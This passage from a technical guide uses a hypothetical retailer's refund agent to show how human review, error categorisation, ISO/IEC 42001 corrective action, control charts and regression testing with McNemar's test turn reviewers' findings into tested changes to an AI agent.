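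For a refund agent, it would be a mistake to test reviewers only if the checklist result is unclear. The retailer's gate would pass every item above, so the 15 missed errors would never be found. The usual objections to testing are weak here because most refunds have a right answer and ten planted cases a week take about 40 minutes to review. The objections are much stronger for an agent that screens job applicants. A checklist is still useful as a first step, because testing detection is pointless if reviewers can't override the agent.

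In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give a framework that helps explain a poor test result. They judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They treat monitoring as signal detection, in which a person gathers cues until they have enough evidence to act. For this to work, the cues must be available, and the person must notice them and interpret them correctly. The person must then be able to intervene, and a suitable intervention must be feasible.

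The retailer could sort its 15 missed errors in this way:

| What went wrong | Missed errors | Likely remedy |
|---|---:|---|
| The review page didn't show the earlier refund | 6 | Add it to the page |
| The page showed it, but the reviewer didn't notice | 5 | Display it beside the proposed amount |
| The reviewer saw it but thought it was for another item | 4 | Show item numbers and train reviewers with examples |

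Talking to reviewers matters as much as reading the logs. In the logs, a reviewer who spots an error but approves a refund anyway, because managers complain about overrides, looks the same as one who missed the error.

### Remedies and their limits

The best supported remedy for over-reliance is to ask people to decide before they see the machine's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) counts this among the "cognitive forcing functions" that earlier research found to be effective. At the gate, software would show the reviewer the customer's message, the order record and the policy, and reveal the agent's refund amount only after the reviewer had entered their own. It would also have to hide the later steps of the trace until then, since they contain the agent's answer. If this added two minutes per case, covering all 500 large refunds would take nearly 17 more hours a week, so the retailer might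 do it for a random 100.

Recording both amounts also lets the retailer measure how far reviewers move towards the agent. Rosbach and colleagues describe a standard measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement)/(advice − first judgement)

If a reviewer would refund €100 for a scratched table, sees that the agent proposed €200 and settles on €150, the weight is 0.5. Moving that far can be reasonable when the advice is sound and independent. It would be worrying if reviewers moved just as far when the agent is wrong as when it is right.

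A cheaper option is to make errors easier to correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort. The retailer's form makes correcting a refund harder than accepting it. Accepting takes one click, while an edit requires a category, a severity, a reason and a corrected output. The retailer could fill in some of those fields automatically, or ask for a short reason for acceptances as well.

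The agent's explanations help reviewers less reliably. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than solving the task alone, but can otherwise increase it. A reviewer can easily check a line reading "€40 refunded on 2 November" with a link to the order record, but not a fluent paragraph about why the customer deserves €60.

The decline in Anthropic's test gives some support for limiting caseloads, but its figure of 50 requests doesn't apply to reviews that take four minutes each. The retailer would have to find its own limit by comparing detection early and late in a shift. Fifty planted errors are too few for that. If reviewers caught 20 of 25 in the morning and 15 of 25 in the afternoon, chance could easily explain the difference. Until the retailer has more data, it could mix review with other work.

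The main argument for rotation is that it protects independence. EDPS describes a proposal by Johann Laux for term limits or rotation in oversight roles, to stop overseers from drifting towards the interests of the organisation they check. That could suit the adjudicators and anyone who audits the reviews. Rotating ordinary reviewers out of the job could backfire, because experienced people relied less on wrong advice in both the mammogram and the pathology experiments. Changing the pairs for double review keeps that experience and still prevents two people from settling into the same habits.

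Adding a second reviewer to every large refund would raise detection from 70% to 91% if the two reviewers missed errors independently, but the gain would be smaller if they tended to miss the same ones. It would also take another 33 hours a week. Redesigning the task may improve detection more and take less time. The payment tool now blocks any refund above the unrefunded part of the price, so reviewers no longer have to check for that error and can concentrate on what code handles badly, such as judging whether a photograph shows the damage the customer describes.

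The retailer should rerun the planted-error test after each change, but small tests will miss real improvements. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of errors caught from 70% to 85%, it needs about 120 planted errors before the change and 120 after. If it plants 20 a week, spread over all 1,000 reviews, the testing takes 12 weeks in total, with 80 minutes of review time each week.

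## From recorded errors to causes and corrective action

In the example week, the retailer's reviewers record 68 errors. Engineers can't tell from 68 separate cases whether the agent needs changing, or how. Staff first have to settle disputed verdicts, group the errors, decide which group matters most and find out why those errors occur. Clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 sets out what the retailer must then do.

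### Disputes and categories

Adjudication comes first, because an engineer who acts on a wrong verdict may break something that works. The two reviewers who judged the same 200 cases disagreed on 16. A senior reviewer should read the trace of each disputed case before looking at either verdict, then decide and write down why. This is the "adjudicated feedback" that NIST asks for. Some disputes arise because the returns policy is unclear, for example about a wardrobe the customer has already assembled. In those cases, the policy's owner should clarify the policy before anyone labels the case.

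If the retailer wrote its error categories in advance, reviewers would tend to force unfamiliar errors into them. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) based the categories in *AgentRx* on observed failures. Three annotators read failed runs step by step and wrote a short description of every failure they saw. They then marked the first failure from which the agent never recovered. They merged related descriptions and kept reading until new traces showed no new kinds of failure, then finalized the definitions. When all three labelled the same 30 runs, their agreement was high, with an average kappa of 0.89.

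The retailer's reviewers reached only 0.56, but their task is harder. They have four minutes to decide whether anything is wrong, whereas the annotators knew that every run had failed and spent at least 20 minutes on a typical one. The retailer can still copy one of the annotators' methods with little effort, by using a short list of yes/no questions for each category to settle borderline cases.

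The annotators ended up with nine categories. The last column counts the 39 failed runs in which an agent handled retail orders and returns.

| Category | What went wrong | Retail runs |
|---|---|---:|
| Under-specified user intent | The agent lacked information it needed | 13 |
| Instruction or plan adherence | The agent ignored an instruction, a policy or the agreed plan | 8 |
| Misinterpretation of tool output | The agent drew a wrong conclusion from a tool's result | 8 |
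| Intent–plan misalignment | The agent misunderstood the goal and planned the wrong task | 6 |
| Intent not supported | The agent had no tool for the request | 2 |
| Invention of new information | The agent added, changed or left out facts without grounds | 1 |
| System failure | The agent couldn't reach a tool | 1 |
| Invalid invocation | The agent called a tool with missing or malformed values | 0 |
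| Guardrails triggered | A safety or access rule blocked the agent | 0 |

The retailer shouldn't expect the same mix, because a language model played the customers and the agent ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The retailer will also need categories of its own, because none of the nine fits an agent that correctly follows an outdated policy page.

### Ranking by frequency and severity

A simple way to rank the categories is to multiply each category's frequency by its loss. Frequency is the weighted estimate, in which each error found at the gate counts once, each error among the flagged cases counts 7.5 times, and each error in the random sample counts 60 times. Loss is the average amount the customer or the retailer would lose per error if nobody corrected it.

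| Category | Gate | Flagged | Random | Estimated errors a week | Average loss | Estimated loss a week |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong returns period | 0 | 2 | 1 | 75 | €180 | €13,500 |
| Wrong item priced | 16 | 6 | 0 | 61 | €90 | €5,490 |
| Damage misjudged from a photograph | 7 | 20 | 1 | 217 | €20 | €4,340 |
| Delivery charge left out | 2 | 12 | 1 | 152 | €5 | €760 |

The returns period ranks first by estimated loss, although reviewers found only three errors in it, the fewest of any category. Of its 75 estimated errors, 60 are extrapolated from a single error in a random sample of 300 cases. The 95% interval for that extrapolation is about 2 to 332 errors among the 18,000 unflagged cases, and at the low end the category would rank third.

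Before spending much on it, the retailer should search its stored traces. All three reviewers' notes mention furniture, and a search of that week's furniture refusals finds 33 wrong ones. That makes the loss about €5,900, which is still the largest, but by a small margin.

Some harms can't sensibly be measured in money. If the agent sent one customer's address to another, the retailer should investigate at once, wherever the error ranks. The Global Harmonization Task Force's *Guidance on corrective action and preventive action and related QMS processes* (2010) recommends criteria for immediate escalation, such as a report alleging death or serious injury. The guidance is non-binding and written for makers of medical devices.

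### Finding the step where a run went wrong

An investigator next looks for the step that made the run fail. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In the kettle case, this was the agent's calculation that it owed €60. The order lookup was correct, and the payment call only carried out the miscalculation. Barke and colleagues instead look for the first failure from which the agent doesn't recover, so they wouldn't count a misread price that the agent corrects two steps later.

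Their annotators took an average of 20 minutes to analyse each retail run. At that speed, the retailer would need almost 23 hours for its 68 errors. It can save time by analysing a few runs from each important category, and software can suggest where to start reading.

Researchers have tested several kinds of software for finding the step that caused a failure. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave a failed run to recent commercial models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and asked them to identify that step. DeFA maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. AgentRx derives rules from the tool descriptions, the company's policy and the run itself, checks each step against them, and passes any violations to a judge model.

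| Failed runs | Method | Exact step found |
|---|---|---:|
| Who&When, short runs (average 9 steps) | Direct question, Zheng and colleagues | 43–52% |
| Who&When, long runs (average 29 steps) | Direct question, Zheng and colleagues | 25–39% |
| Who&When, all 184 runs | DeFA, Deng and colleagues | 49–53% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | DeFA, Deng and colleagues | 76–80% |
| 39 retail runs | AgentRx, Barke and colleagues | 43% |

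The retailer should expect a result closer to 50% than 80%. Who&When Pro uses deliberately inserted errors, which seem to be easier to find. In Deng and colleagues' tests, even asking directly was enough to find about 70% of them, compared with 15% to 18% on the original Who&When. DeFA came within three steps of the right answer in about 70% of the Who&When runs, but that margin can cover most of a nine-step run. Some of the misses may also be defensible, since human labels for the decisive step are often ambiguous, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026).

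Software is worse at naming the kind of error. DeFA chose the right category in at most 41% of runs. AgentRx did so in 47% of the retail runs, but in a breakdown by category it never identified under-specified intent, the most common kind of error. It can also mistake a symptom for the cause. In one run, an agent based its plan on a PDF download that had not happened. AgentRx attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the agent much later.

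Zheng and colleagues found signs that models could do better. A small Qwen model identified the right step in at most 14% of short runs, while a simple classifier using the model's internal activations identified it in 48%. The classifier had the advantage of training on labelled runs, and a retailer that rents a commercial model can't read its activations.

An investigator can test a suspected step by changing it. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes a method called DoVer, which alters the state of a run partway through and checks whether the failure disappears. In the kettle example, engineers could correct the sum to €20 and let the agent continue with a copy of the payment tool that can't send money. They should repeat the test several times, because the agent can act differently each time.

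### From the step to the cause

The cause of an error often lies outside the faulty step. In one of the furniture cases, a customer asked to return an armchair 45 days after delivery. The agent searched the retailer's help pages, found one that gave a 30-day limit, and refused. It read the page correctly, but seven weeks earlier the retailer had extended the limit for furniture to 60 days and left the old page where the agent could find it.

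A common technique is to keep asking why. The agent refused because it found the old page, and the page was still there because the procedure for changing a policy didn't assign anyone to remove it. According to the Global Harmonization Task Force, a failure to act counts as a cause only if somebody already had a duty to act. So the cause here is the gap in the procedure, and it would be a mistake to blame the employee who published the new policy.

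The questions could go on indefinitely, so the Task Force recommends setting an end point, for instance when the causes found account for 80% of the effects. It also warns against stopping too early, because most events have several causes.

Comparing parts of the system can rule out the common explanation that the model isn't good enough. Wu and colleagues replaced the language model in their customer-service agent, and the share of questions matched to the right help article changed by less than one percentage point. The bigger problem was an earlier component that ranked the articles, so buying a more expensive model would have made almost no difference.

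### When a wrong output is a nonconformity

Clause 10.2 applies "when a nonconformity occurs", but ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't specify whether one wrong refund counts as one. ISO 9001 is more helpful because its version of the clause covers nonconformities that arise from complaints. Auditor Training Online's *ISO 9001 Clause 10.2 Nonconformity and Corrective Action* links that clause to a separate one on nonconforming outputs, which ISO/IEC 42001 lacks.

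The retailer could adopt one of three rules. Suppose four of its 68 errors are serious, meaning each would cost someone at least €250.

| Rule | Nonconformities that week | What it misses | Temptation |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Every error | 68 | Only errors that reviewers miss | Pass doubtful cases to avoid paperwork |
| Any breach of a set limit, such as nine errors in the random sample | 0 | Rare errors, such as the furniture refusals | Set a lenient limit, or overlook the ninth error |
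| Any serious error | 4 | Frequent small errors, such as missing delivery charges | Grade serious errors as medium |

The definition of a nonconformity supports the first rule, because the retailer's own promises and rules count as requirements. The retailer has promised customers 60 days to return furniture, and each wrong refusal breaks that promise, however low the overall error rate. It also cannot treat breaches of a rule as acceptable if the rule is absolute, such as its ban on refunding more than the price paid.

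However, the standard's guidance on testing mentions "acceptable error rates", so its drafters evidently expected some errors. Treating every error as a nonconformity also sounds unworkable, because fully investigating all 68 would take about a third as long as the reviews themselves.

Clause 10.2 requires the organisation to evaluate whether it needs to remove the cause of a nonconformity, but it doesn't require a full investigation of every one. Corrective action must be "appropriate to the effects". The Global Harmonization Task Force likewise accepts that a manufacturer may correct a problem without removing its cause if the problem carries little risk or is unlikely to recur, as long as the manufacturer keeps monitoring for a pattern.

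The best approach is therefore to record and correct every error as a nonconformity and use thresholds to decide when to investigate. The retailer could investigate after any serious error, any breach of an absolute rule, a third error of the same kind in four weeks, or a signal from the control chart. Reviewers then have less reason to hide an error, because most entries need only a line of explanation. Managers could still grade errors leniently to avoid investigations, so an adjudicator should check a sample of the grades.

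The number of nonconformities depends on how many cases people review and which ones. Management review must cover trends in nonconformities, so the retailer should show the estimated error rate alongside the count. Otherwise, managers might cut reviews and mistake the lower count for an improvement in the agent.

### A control chart for the error rate

A control chart plots a rate over time with limits that separate ordinary variation from a probable change. ELFT's *P Chart Formulas* (2017), from an English health service trust, gives the usual limit for a proportion, three standard errors above the average. If the error rate in the retailer's random sample is usually 1%, the limit for 300 cases is

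upper limit = p̄ + 3 × √(p̄(1 − p̄)/n) = 0.01 + 3 × √(0.01 × 0.99/300) ≈ 0.027

The upper limit is 2.7%, or 8.2 errors, so nine or more errors in a week signal a change. The lower limit is below zero, so a single good week can never show that the agent has improved.

The formula treats the count as if it followed a normal curve, which is a rough approximation when the average is only three errors. On a normal curve, a value above the limit would occur by chance in 0.135% of weeks. An exact calculation gives 0.36% for nine or more errors, or about once in five years. The approximation works much better in ELFT's example, where the defect rate is 67%. An alternative, described in SAS's *Constructing Charts for Proportion Nonconforming (p Charts)*, is to choose an acceptable chance of a false alarm and derive the limit from that.

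| Errors that trigger an alarm | Chance in a week at the usual 1% | Chance in a week if the rate doubles to 2% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 | 3.3% | 39% |
| 8 | 1.1% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 15% |

The retailer already restores fuller review at eight errors. A higher limit for investigations makes sense if a false alarm is more burdensome there. eCampusOntario uses two standard errors instead of three in a worked example about batteries. For the retailer, that would mean a limit of seven errors and a false alarm more than once a year.

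Even a doubled error rate would take nearly seven weeks on average to produce nine errors in one week. NCSS's *P Charts* warns that this kind of chart is poor at detecting small shifts and gradual trends. Adding up the errors over four weeks would make a doubled rate easier to detect and cause fewer false alarms. The limit for 1,200 cases is 23 errors, and a doubled rate would reach it about 61% of the time. Checking the four weeks separately would raise at least one alarm 48% of the time.

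### Clause 10.2 in order

**React and contain.** The organisation must first control and correct the nonconformity. *Nonconformity and Corrective Action Procedure*, from the US medical regulator FDA, quotes the ISO 9000 definition of a correction as "action to eliminate a detected nonconformity". Refunding the armchair is a correction, but it doesn't protect the next customer from the same error, so the retailer should also pass furniture returns to support staff until it understands the problem.

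**Deal with the consequences.** The retailer needs to find everyone whom the agent wrongly refused, including customers who never complained.

After finding the cause of an error, the organization should look for other cases with the same cause rather than the same symptom. A search for more furniture refusals would miss an outdated page about gifts.

**Act.** The organisation must implement any action needed. Deleting the old page removes the immediate source of the error, but the organisation must change the policy procedure to remove the cause. The Global Harmonization Task Force warns that a new procedure and training may not be enough alone, so software should block a policy change until someone confirms that the pages match.

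Before it sees the results, the retailer should choose how to test whether the corrective action worked. Its random sample would be a poor test, because in most weeks the sample would contain no wrong refusals for furniture even if nobody had fixed the problem.

**The organization must change the management system if necessary and keep records.** The retailer's risk assessment didn't mention outdated sources, so it needs an update. The records must cover the nature of the nonconformity, the actions taken and their results.

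### A completed record

The record for the furniture error counts days from the review that found the armchair case.

| Field | Entry in corrective action no. 20 |
|---|---|
| Nonconformity | Day 1: agent refused a refund on a €180 armchair 45 days after delivery, although the policy allows 60 days |
| Reason for investigating | Third error of this kind in four weeks |
| Containment and correction | Day 1: support staff took over furniture returns and refunded the armchair |
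| Consequences | Day 3: trace search found 224 wrong refusals in seven weeks. By day 12 the retailer had offered every customer a refund |
| Cause | Agent's search returned an old page with a 30-day limit. The policy procedure gave nobody the job of updating such pages |
| Similar cases | Two more outdated pages, on gifts and electrical goods, and nine wrong refusals |
| Action | Day 5: staff removed all three pages. Day 10: software began to block policy changes until a named owner confirms that every page matches, and the agent resumed furniture returns |
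| Test, set on day 5 | No wrong refusals for six weeks among furniture returned 31 to 60 days after delivery, and no outdated page after the next policy change |
| Result | Day 52: no wrong refusals in 190 requests. Day 60: policy change affected four pages, all correct on the day |
| Management system | Policy procedure and risk assessment revised, "outdated source" added to the error categories |
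| Closed | Day 61, by a manager who had no part in the action |

All 190 decisions were correct, so by the rule of three, the remaining error rate for these requests is below about 1.6%, with 95% confidence. But deleting the old page would have been enough to pass that part of the test. The new procedure wasn't tested until the policy change on day 60, so closing the record on day 52 would have been too early.

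## Changing the agent and testing the change

The retailer stopped the agent from incorrectly refusing furniture cases by deleting a page, without changing the agent's instructions or model. Other errors need different changes, which vary in how quickly they take effect, how easily the retailer can undo them and how many unrelated cases they may affect.

### Where to make the correction

| What changes | Example | Review data it needs | How it can fail |
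|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base | Delete the page with the 30-day limit | The page the agent read, and what was wrong or missing | Another page repeats the old limit |
| Instructions or rules | Tell the agent to deduct earlier refunds | The step where the run went wrong, and why | The agent ignores the new line or applies it too widely |
| Tool permissions | Block refunds above the unrefunded part of the price | Tool calls with their amounts, and the severity of the error | The block also stops legitimate payments |
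| Search | Rank the furniture page above the general returns page | The right page for each question, and the wrong pages ranked above it | Ranking gets worse for questions outside the training data |
| Automated judge | Add earlier refunds to its criteria | People's verdicts on cases the judge flagged and cases it passed | The judge flags more correct cases, or still misses other errors |
| Model training | Train on reviewers' corrected outputs | Often hundreds of corrected outputs, or pairs of better and worse ones | The model copies reviewers' mistakes or loses other skills |

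Staff can edit a page, an instruction or a permission in minutes and undo the edit just as quickly. Retraining a model usually takes days or weeks and can change its behaviour on any kind of case, including kinds nobody thought to test.

One error may need two changes. The block on the payment tool stops the €60 kettle refund whatever the agent decides, which an instruction can't guarantee. But the customer then gets nothing unless the agent works out that €20 is still owed, so the retailer also has to put the rule about earlier refunds in the instructions.

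Traces help staff distinguish errors that look the same to the customer. In the customer-service system that Wu and colleagues describe, a wrong answer leads to a new help article if no existing article covers the question. If the right article exists but ranks too low, engineers retrain the ranking component. If the language model had the right article but chose another, the case becomes training data for that choice.

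Changing the automated judge improves the checking but does not change the agent. Running both the old and new judges on the same week's cases would show whether a rise in flags comes from the judge or from the agent.

### Training on corrected outputs and on preferences

Supervised fine-tuning uses examples that pair an input *x* with a correct output *y*. For the kettle, the input would be the customer's message, the order record and the policy, and the output would be the reviewer's correction, a payment of €20. A language model writes in small units called tokens. Training adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce

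loss = −Σ log π(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>t−1</sub>)

where π is the probability the model gives to each token of the correct output, given the input and the tokens before it. The loss falls as the correct output becomes more likely. The €60 that the agent wrongly paid doesn't appear in the example at all.

Preference training includes it. Each example has one input, a preferred output y<sub>w</sub> and a rejected output y<sub>l</sub>. In a widely used method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), the loss for one example is

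loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y<sub>w</sub>|x)/π<sub>0</sub>(y<sub>w</sub>|x)) − log(π(y<sub>l</sub>|x)/π<sub>0</sub>(y<sub>l</sub>|x))])

Here π<sub>0</sub> is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, σ(z) is 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), and a larger β keeps the model closer to the copy. The loss falls when the preferred output gains probability relative to the rejected one, both measured against the copy. The loss can fall even when both outputs become less likely, if the rejected one's probability drops more, so engineers still have to check what the trained model writes.

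The agent's output and the reviewer's correction form a preference pair for training. The two should differ only in what was wrong. If the reviewer also rewrites the greeting, the model may learn to prefer the new greeting.

### Three systems that turn review into changes

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Airbnb in which support staff gave feedback while they served customers. (The "agent" in the title is a person.) A model suggested two replies in random order. The support worker marked which was better and by how much, noted whether they would use it and why, rated the documents behind it, and named any missing documents. Forty people did this for more than 5,000 cases, at about 11 a day each. The median times for the four steps add up to nearly six minutes a case, or about an hour a day per person.

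A language model and human reviewers then checked the labels against what staff had sent, looking for contradictions such as a worker who quoted a refund policy to a customer but marked the policy document irrelevant. Filtering removed 14% of the examples before Airbnb retrained the search and ranking models, and 35% before it retrained the model that writes replies. Airbnb trained the reply model with ORPO, a relative of DPO that adds the fine-tuning loss on the preferred output to a comparison of the odds of the preferred and rejected outputs. ORPO doesn't need a frozen copy of the model.

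| Measure | Before | After training on separately collected labels | After training on live labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of relevant documents that search found in its first 75 | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Share of the top eight documents that were relevant | 35.7% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
| Helpfulness score | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap between the sources the model and people cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
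| Response correctness | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Labels that people made offline, in spreadsheets and a labelling tool, produced 40% to 70% of each gain. The clearer advantage of live feedback is speed, since the offline process took three months per update and the live one takes weeks. The test cases came from the live process, which may favour models trained on the same kind of label. The last comparison changed the search and writing models together, so it doesn't separate their effects.

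When staff named missing documents during the conversation, reviewers agreed with 76.5% of their labels, compared with 63.9% when staff named them afterwards. Staff could do the other three feedback steps later without any clear loss. The retailer could therefore ask support staff who take over an escalated case to name the missing policy page during the conversation, and leave the other steps for later review.

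Wu and colleagues separate feedback from changes to the agent more strictly. Production traces go into review queues and replay sets (stored conversations that engineers run again), and never directly alter the prompts, rules or help articles. When the system hands a conversation to a person, support staff see its attempted reply beside up to 50 candidate articles and pick the correct article. If that article ranked too low, it becomes a positive example for the ranking component, with seven wrong articles as negatives.

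The team replayed 200 development conversations in three rounds to improve the prompt for the final decision. They froze the retrieved articles and the grading so that only the prompt differed. After each round, they examined the answers that had changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong, and a person approved each small edit. The share of conversations with every turn right rose from 79.0% to 83.5%, with nearly all of the gain in the first round. The edits were based on the same conversations used to measure the gain, so the gain on new ones would probably be smaller.

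A sealed set of another 200 conversations, which the team kept out of training, gives better evidence. Retraining the ranking component raised accuracy on this set from 86.5% to 88.5%. DPO on 117 pairs from development failures, with the old ranking component, raised it to 90.5%, and the two changes together reached 92.5%. Of the pairs, 53 taught the model to ask for detail instead of choosing a wrong article, 26 taught it to answer instead of asking needlessly, and 38 replaced one article with a better one. Training on only the first kind could have made the system ask too many questions.

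The team also tested whether the ranking component had lost general ability. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the number of company questions it ranked correctly from 21 to 24 out of 37, but lowered its average on six public tests from 66.1 to 65.6. A version that also learned to imitate a teacher model's relevance scores got 28 right and averaged 66.6. A gain of seven questions is weak evidence. However, on 409 turns from the sealed conversations, the same version put the right article first 79.2% of the time, up from 69.4%.

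*AGENT GYM* (Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) leaves the agent unchanged and corrects its output afterwards. An expert describes an error in ordinary language, and a language model drafts a rule with conditions and a correction. A program then checks that the rule has a valid form and matches the case in question, and finds which other stored cases it would match. If the rule matches cases it shouldn't, the language model narrows the conditions and the program checks again, up to three times. The expert sees a warning if the problem remains, and no rule takes effect until a person approves it.

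Suppose a reviewer at the retailer writes "deduct earlier refunds". The first draft might apply to any order with an earlier refund, and the check would find a stored case in which that refund was for a different item, a toaster. The next draft would apply only when both refunds have the same item number. The program tests only a sample, though, so with 100 stored cases there is about a 90% chance of missing a side effect that occurs once in 1,000 cases.

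Omran and colleagues describe this check as guaranteeing that rules are correct, which is too strong. The check verifies when a rule applies, but some rules then ask a language model to write the correction, and a matching condition doesn't show that the correction is right. The design also suits their example, invoice processing, better than it suits refunds. A rule can correct an invoice decision before anyone acts on it, but it can't correct a payment the refund agent has already sent, so the retailer would have to place the rules between the agent and the payment tool.

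Rules also accumulate. Each rule in AGENT GYM has a switch that disables it without deleting its history. The program backs up all the rules before each change and checks for conflicts. If a rule applies constantly, Omran and colleagues recommend moving its logic into the agent and retiring the rule, but the software doesn't yet do this. It also doesn't track whether each rule's corrections are right.

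### What people decide in each system

| System | Decisions people make | Work software does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Which reply to send, which is better, which documents matter | Filters labels, retrains models and tests them | Live pilot with 40 staff and over 5,000 cases, tested on later cases |
| Wu and colleagues | The right labels, and approval of prompt edits | Replays failures and suggests where they arose | 200 sealed conversations, with no claim of statistical significance |
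| Omran and colleagues | Whether to approve each rule | Drafts rules, tests them and applies them | Working software for invoices, with no measured gain in accuracy |

The Airbnb pilot is the largest. People preferred the retrained model's reply in 60% of comparisons and the old model's in 33%, and staff used the retrained model's suggestions more often. But the pilot was short and didn't measure whether customers were more satisfied. At Airbnb, a person decides whether to send each reply, a safeguard the refund agent lacks for most cases.

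Wu and colleagues' experiments show more clearly which change caused which gain. Their comparison after launch covered 1,508 conversations per system, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison of that size would normally be, because customers reached the old and new systems by different routes and may have had different problems.

None of the three papers compares changes that people approved with changes that software released on its own. The case for human approval therefore rests more on accountability and the harm a bad change could do than on evidence that approvers catch bad changes.

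### Planned changes under clauses 6.3 and 8.1

Clause 6.3 of ISO/IEC 42001, "Planning of changes", concerns changes to the AI management system, as Advisera's *ISO 42001 Requirements* explains, so it does not cover every new version of an agent. The 2015 edition of ISO 9001 has the same core sentence for quality systems, which deGRANDSON's *ISO 9001 All* quotes: such changes "shall be carried out in a planned manner". ISO 9001 adds points to consider, including the purpose of the change and its potential consequences, but the shared text that ISO/IEC 42001 uses does not include them.

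Moving 100 weekly reviews to the random sample, or letting a different manager approve releases, would fall under clause 6.3. Adding a line to the agent's instructions ordinarily falls under clause 8.1, which requires the organisation to control planned changes, review the consequences of unintended ones, and act to reduce any harm. Clause 8.2 also requires a new risk assessment when the organisation proposes a significant change. By contrast, the contents list of CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard, *prEN 18286*, includes a separate clause titled "Changes to AI systems".

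The event that makes a change necessary may be unexpected, according to guidance for standards writers that the Japanese Standards Association (JSA) published in translation. The change still has to be planned, but the amount of planning can vary with its complexity and importance. The retailer doesn't need a month of testing before it passes furniture returns to support staff. It could agree on a few such emergency measures in advance and let whoever is on duty use them.

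Some changes to an agent come from outside the organization that uses it. ISACA's *Effective Change Management to Mitigate AI Risks* warns that models that update themselves may begin to interpret inputs in unintended ways. A retailer that rents a model should ask its supplier for a fixed version and treat each new version as a change to test. Clause 8.1 also covers suppliers, so the retailer is still responsible when its supplier changes the model.

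### Building a regression set

If the regression set held only past errors like the kettle refund, engineers could see what a new version fixed but would probably miss what it broke. Suppose the retailer stores 600 cases: 200 past errors and 400 randomly chosen cases that the agent got right, including refusals.

Traces and review records supply most of what each case needs, but they hold results only for the tool calls the old version made. If the new version looks up a second order that the old one never opened, no stored result exists for it, so engineers need a test copy of the order database as well as a dummy payment tool.

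The set also goes out of date. When the retailer extended furniture returns to 60 days, the right answer changed for every stored refusal between day 31 and day 60. Staff should check the affected cases whenever a policy changes, or they will reject a good version of the agent for following the new rules.

Engineers who test against the same cases every week gradually tune the agent to them. The retailer can keep a smaller sealed set for final checks and replace it from time to time, because engineers learn something about its contents from each failed check. Cases used in training belong in neither set. Because a third of the 600 cases are past errors, the agent's score on the full set is a poor guide to its error rate with customers.

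### Comparing two versions on the same cases

To stop the agent from pricing the wrong item, engineers write version 32 of its instructions, which tells it to match the customer's description to an item number before calculating a refund. They run versions 31 and 32 on all 600 cases.

| | Version 32 right | Version 32 wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Version 31 right | 468 | 12 | 480 |
| Version 31 wrong | 30 | 90 | 120 |
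| Total | 498 | 102 | 600 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 83%. Because both versions faced the same cases, engineers can set aside the 558 on which they agree and look at the 42 on which they differ. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) calls these "fixes" and "breaks". If the versions were equally good, each of the 42 would be as likely to be a fix as a break, and there would be about 21 of each. McNemar's test measures how far the result departs from that. In the form that *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses to compare prompts, the statistic is

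χ² = (fixes − breaks)²/(fixes + breaks) = (30 − 12)²/(30 + 12) = 18²/42 ≈ 7.7

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value of 7.7 or more would occur about 0.6% of the time. The 95% interval for the gain in accuracy is about 0.9 to 5.1 percentage points.

The formula is an approximation. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses a corrected version for 25 or more differing cases and an exact calculation for fewer. The correction subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring, which gives 6.9 here. The exact probability is 0.8%, so the choice makes no practical difference with 42 cases. It matters more with five cases, where even five fixes and no breaks have an exact probability of 6%.

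The test requires separate counts of fixes and breaks, not just the net gain, and Wu and colleagues didn't publish those counts. Their best system got 185 of the 200 sealed conversations right and the original got 173, a gain of 12. That could mean 12 fixes and no breaks, which would be very strong evidence (an exact probability of 0.05%), or as many as 27 fixes and 15 breaks, which chance could produce about 9% of the time.

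Language models don't always give the same answer twice, so some fixes and breaks are noise. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reran unchanged models on the same questions. Anthropic's Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed problems the first time and 8 the second, but its verdict changed on 7 of the 18. On other sets of problems, its verdicts hardly changed. The retailer can measure this noise by running version 31 twice and comparing the results. If that produced ten apparent fixes and ten apparent breaks, nearly half of the 42 differences between the versions might be noise.

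Cases can also share a cause. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) cautions that McNemar's test treats pairs of runs as independent even when several come from the same task, so the paper also counts the tasks that gained and lost. If 20 of the 30 fixes involved the same confusing product listing, the statistic would greatly overstate the retailer's evidence of a general improvement.

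Engineers usually test several versions of a change. If they test ten versions that are no better than the current agent, and the tests are independent, there is about a 22% chance that at least one will look significantly better. This is a reason to pick the best version on the open set and then test it once on the sealed set.

### Reading the 12 broken cases

McNemar's statistic counts every fix and every break equally, and it doesn't show why the new version failed. It would still be 7.7 if the 30 fixes had saved €5 each and one of the 12 breaks had sent a customer's address to a stranger. Reading the traces of the 12 breaks takes less than an hour at the usual four minutes each, and might produce this list.

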